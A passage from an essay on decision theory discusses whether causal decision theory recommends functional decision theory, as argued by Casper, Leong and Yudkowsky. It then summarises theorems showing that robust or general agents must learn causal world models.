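Casper says decision theory is about which source code to run, and that asking which choice to make with some unpredictable free will misleads us. Suppose a programmer uses causal decision theory to choose the code for a robot that will face Newcomb's problem. The predictor will read the code before filling the boxes, so she writes code that takes one box, and the robot gets the million dollars. The code causes both the prediction and the robot's choice, so no causation runs backwards in time. Casper concludes that using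 causal decision theory to choose source code gives us functional decision theory, in which we ask what would follow if the theory itself recommended a different action.

Leong saw that this might look self-defeating, because if we conclude that causal decision theory was a mistake, we seem to have little reason to trust the replacement it recommends. He answered that the replacement is one step towards reflective equilibrium, the state we reach by adjusting our principles and judgements until they fit together. We have to start reasoning from somewhere, and we may later reject that starting point. In a comment on Casper's post, he argued that causal decision theory doesn't recommend itself while functional decision theory does, so the adjustments lead from the first to the second.

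But in another comment, Yudkowsky denied that causal decision theory recommends functional decision theory. He said it recommends a different program, which he called "Son-of-CDT". To see the difference, suppose the programmer writes her code at noon and the robot will meet two predictors. One will read the code at one o'clock. The other worked out that morning what code she would write and what it would do, and has already filled his boxes.

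| | Predictor who reads the code at one o'clock | Predictor who filled his boxes in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Code that causal decision theory recommends at noon | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| Functional decision theory | Take one box | Take one box |

By her reasoning, what she writes at noon can't affect the money in the second predictor's boxes, so the robot may as well take the extra $1,000. She would also write the code so that the robot stuck to this plan. The adjustments could stop there, with a robot that treats predictors differently depending on whether they acted before or after noon. We may object that this is arbitrary, which is a fair consideration in reflective equilibrium, but causal decision theory doesn't imply that objection.

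Even if the recommendation were for functional decision theory, it wouldn't show that the theory is rational, because a program can be useful without being rational. Yudkowsky imagines someone who rewards only programs that choose the alphabetically first option. Anyone who met him would want to run such a program, without concluding that alphabetical order is the right basis for decisions. Casper made a similar point about a "mind police" that destroys anyone who uses a certain theory. He thought that no theory worth having recommends itself in every situation, and Leong agreed that he had been too quick to assume that a good theory should.

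So causal decision theory doesn't refute itself. A causal theorist can want one-boxing code in advance and still think it right to take both boxes when the moment comes, because he has found only that some people will pay him to be a different sort of agent. Petra's almanac was different because it implied that she was going wrong by following it.

The argument can still lead someone to correct themselves if they hold a further belief. In the comments, Leong suggested that a robot's algorithm is probably good if it is the one someone would choose to prepare the robot for a wide variety of circumstances. A causal theorist who accepts this and expects many predictors to read the robot's code will find that his own calculations count against his theory. He has no reason to change his mind if he doesn't accept Leong's suggestion.

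Even people who accept a circular defence have to decide which circumstances to prepare for. One reader described a predictor who strands people in the desert if they would keep a promise to pay him a tenth of their income every year in exchange for rescue. He leaves causal decision theorists alone because they would stop paying once they were safe. Someone who expected to meet many such predictors might not want to use functional decision theory. Leong also conceded that people could remove the inconsistency in a different order, holding other assumptions fixed. If they keep the judgement that the money in Newcomb's problem is already in the boxes, they will take both boxes. Reflective equilibrium allows people to reject the method of reasoning they started with, but two careful people can still reach different conclusions.

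### What successful agents must have learned

Perhaps successful ways of reasoning about counterfactuals can differ only so much. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well enough with changes to its environment must have learned how the environment's parts affect one another.

An agent's choices can reveal this. Suppose a forecaster earns a point for guessing correctly whether the grass will be wet. We tell him that someone will either turn on the sprinkler or cover the grass to keep it dry, and we vary the chance of the cover. He guesses "wet" when that chance is below 37.5 per cent and "dry" when it is higher, so at 37.5 per cent the grass must be equally likely to be wet or dry. The sprinkler is then on 62.5 per cent of the time, so we can infer from his guesses alone that it wets the grass on 50/62.5, or 80 per cent, of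 those occasions.

The general theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, that its decision doesn't affect the things its payoff depends on, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. If the agent chooses optimally after every change in a certain large class, then in almost all cases its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its payoff. The exceptions require very particular numbers. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can work out how to choose well after the changes.

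Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of the environment, that there are finitely many states and each can be reached from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. Suppose a robot will pull a stiff lever 100 times and has to choose between two goals: that the lever moves at most 30 times, or that it moves more than 30. We can estimate how likely a pull is to move the lever by varying the number 30 and watching which goal the robot chooses.

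Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and *δ* its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then we can recover an estimate of *P* from its choices whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. They can choose perfectly, and their choices need not carry any information about these probabilities.

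The theorem measures success in the actual environment. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that an agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Applied to Ida before the wet summer, the procedure would recover her list. So agents are guaranteed to agree about what their actions lead to only if they actually succeed, not if they merely approve of their own methods.

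They can still differ about a particular case, as the two models of the drug trial did. Suppose two robots know that a pull moves the lever half the time, whichever hand they use. If the lever jams when one of them pulls with its left hand, they can disagree about whether the right hand would have moved it and still be equally good at planning, because each pull uses only one hand. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves the general result, assuming only that an agent does well on average over a range of test goals and allowing it to choose at random. Even if the agent's behaviour perfectly reveals the probability of each action's possible results, these probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened in a single case. They do if each action in each state has only one possible result.

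Nayebi says we need a structural causal model that specifies how chance affects the different actions together to settle the question about the lever. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that simulate what follows from an action. A system may produce a believable future for each of two actions, but if hidden background conditions differ between the two futures, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the action.

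To interpret the recovered probabilities as effects, Nayebi also assumes that when an agent chooses an action, the results are approximately the same as if someone had intervened to set that action. This is reasonable for a robot and a lever, but not in Newcomb's problem, where choosing one box is a sign that the box is full but doesn't cause it to be full. The theorem can't show whether signs or effects should guide the choice, because it applies only where the two agree.
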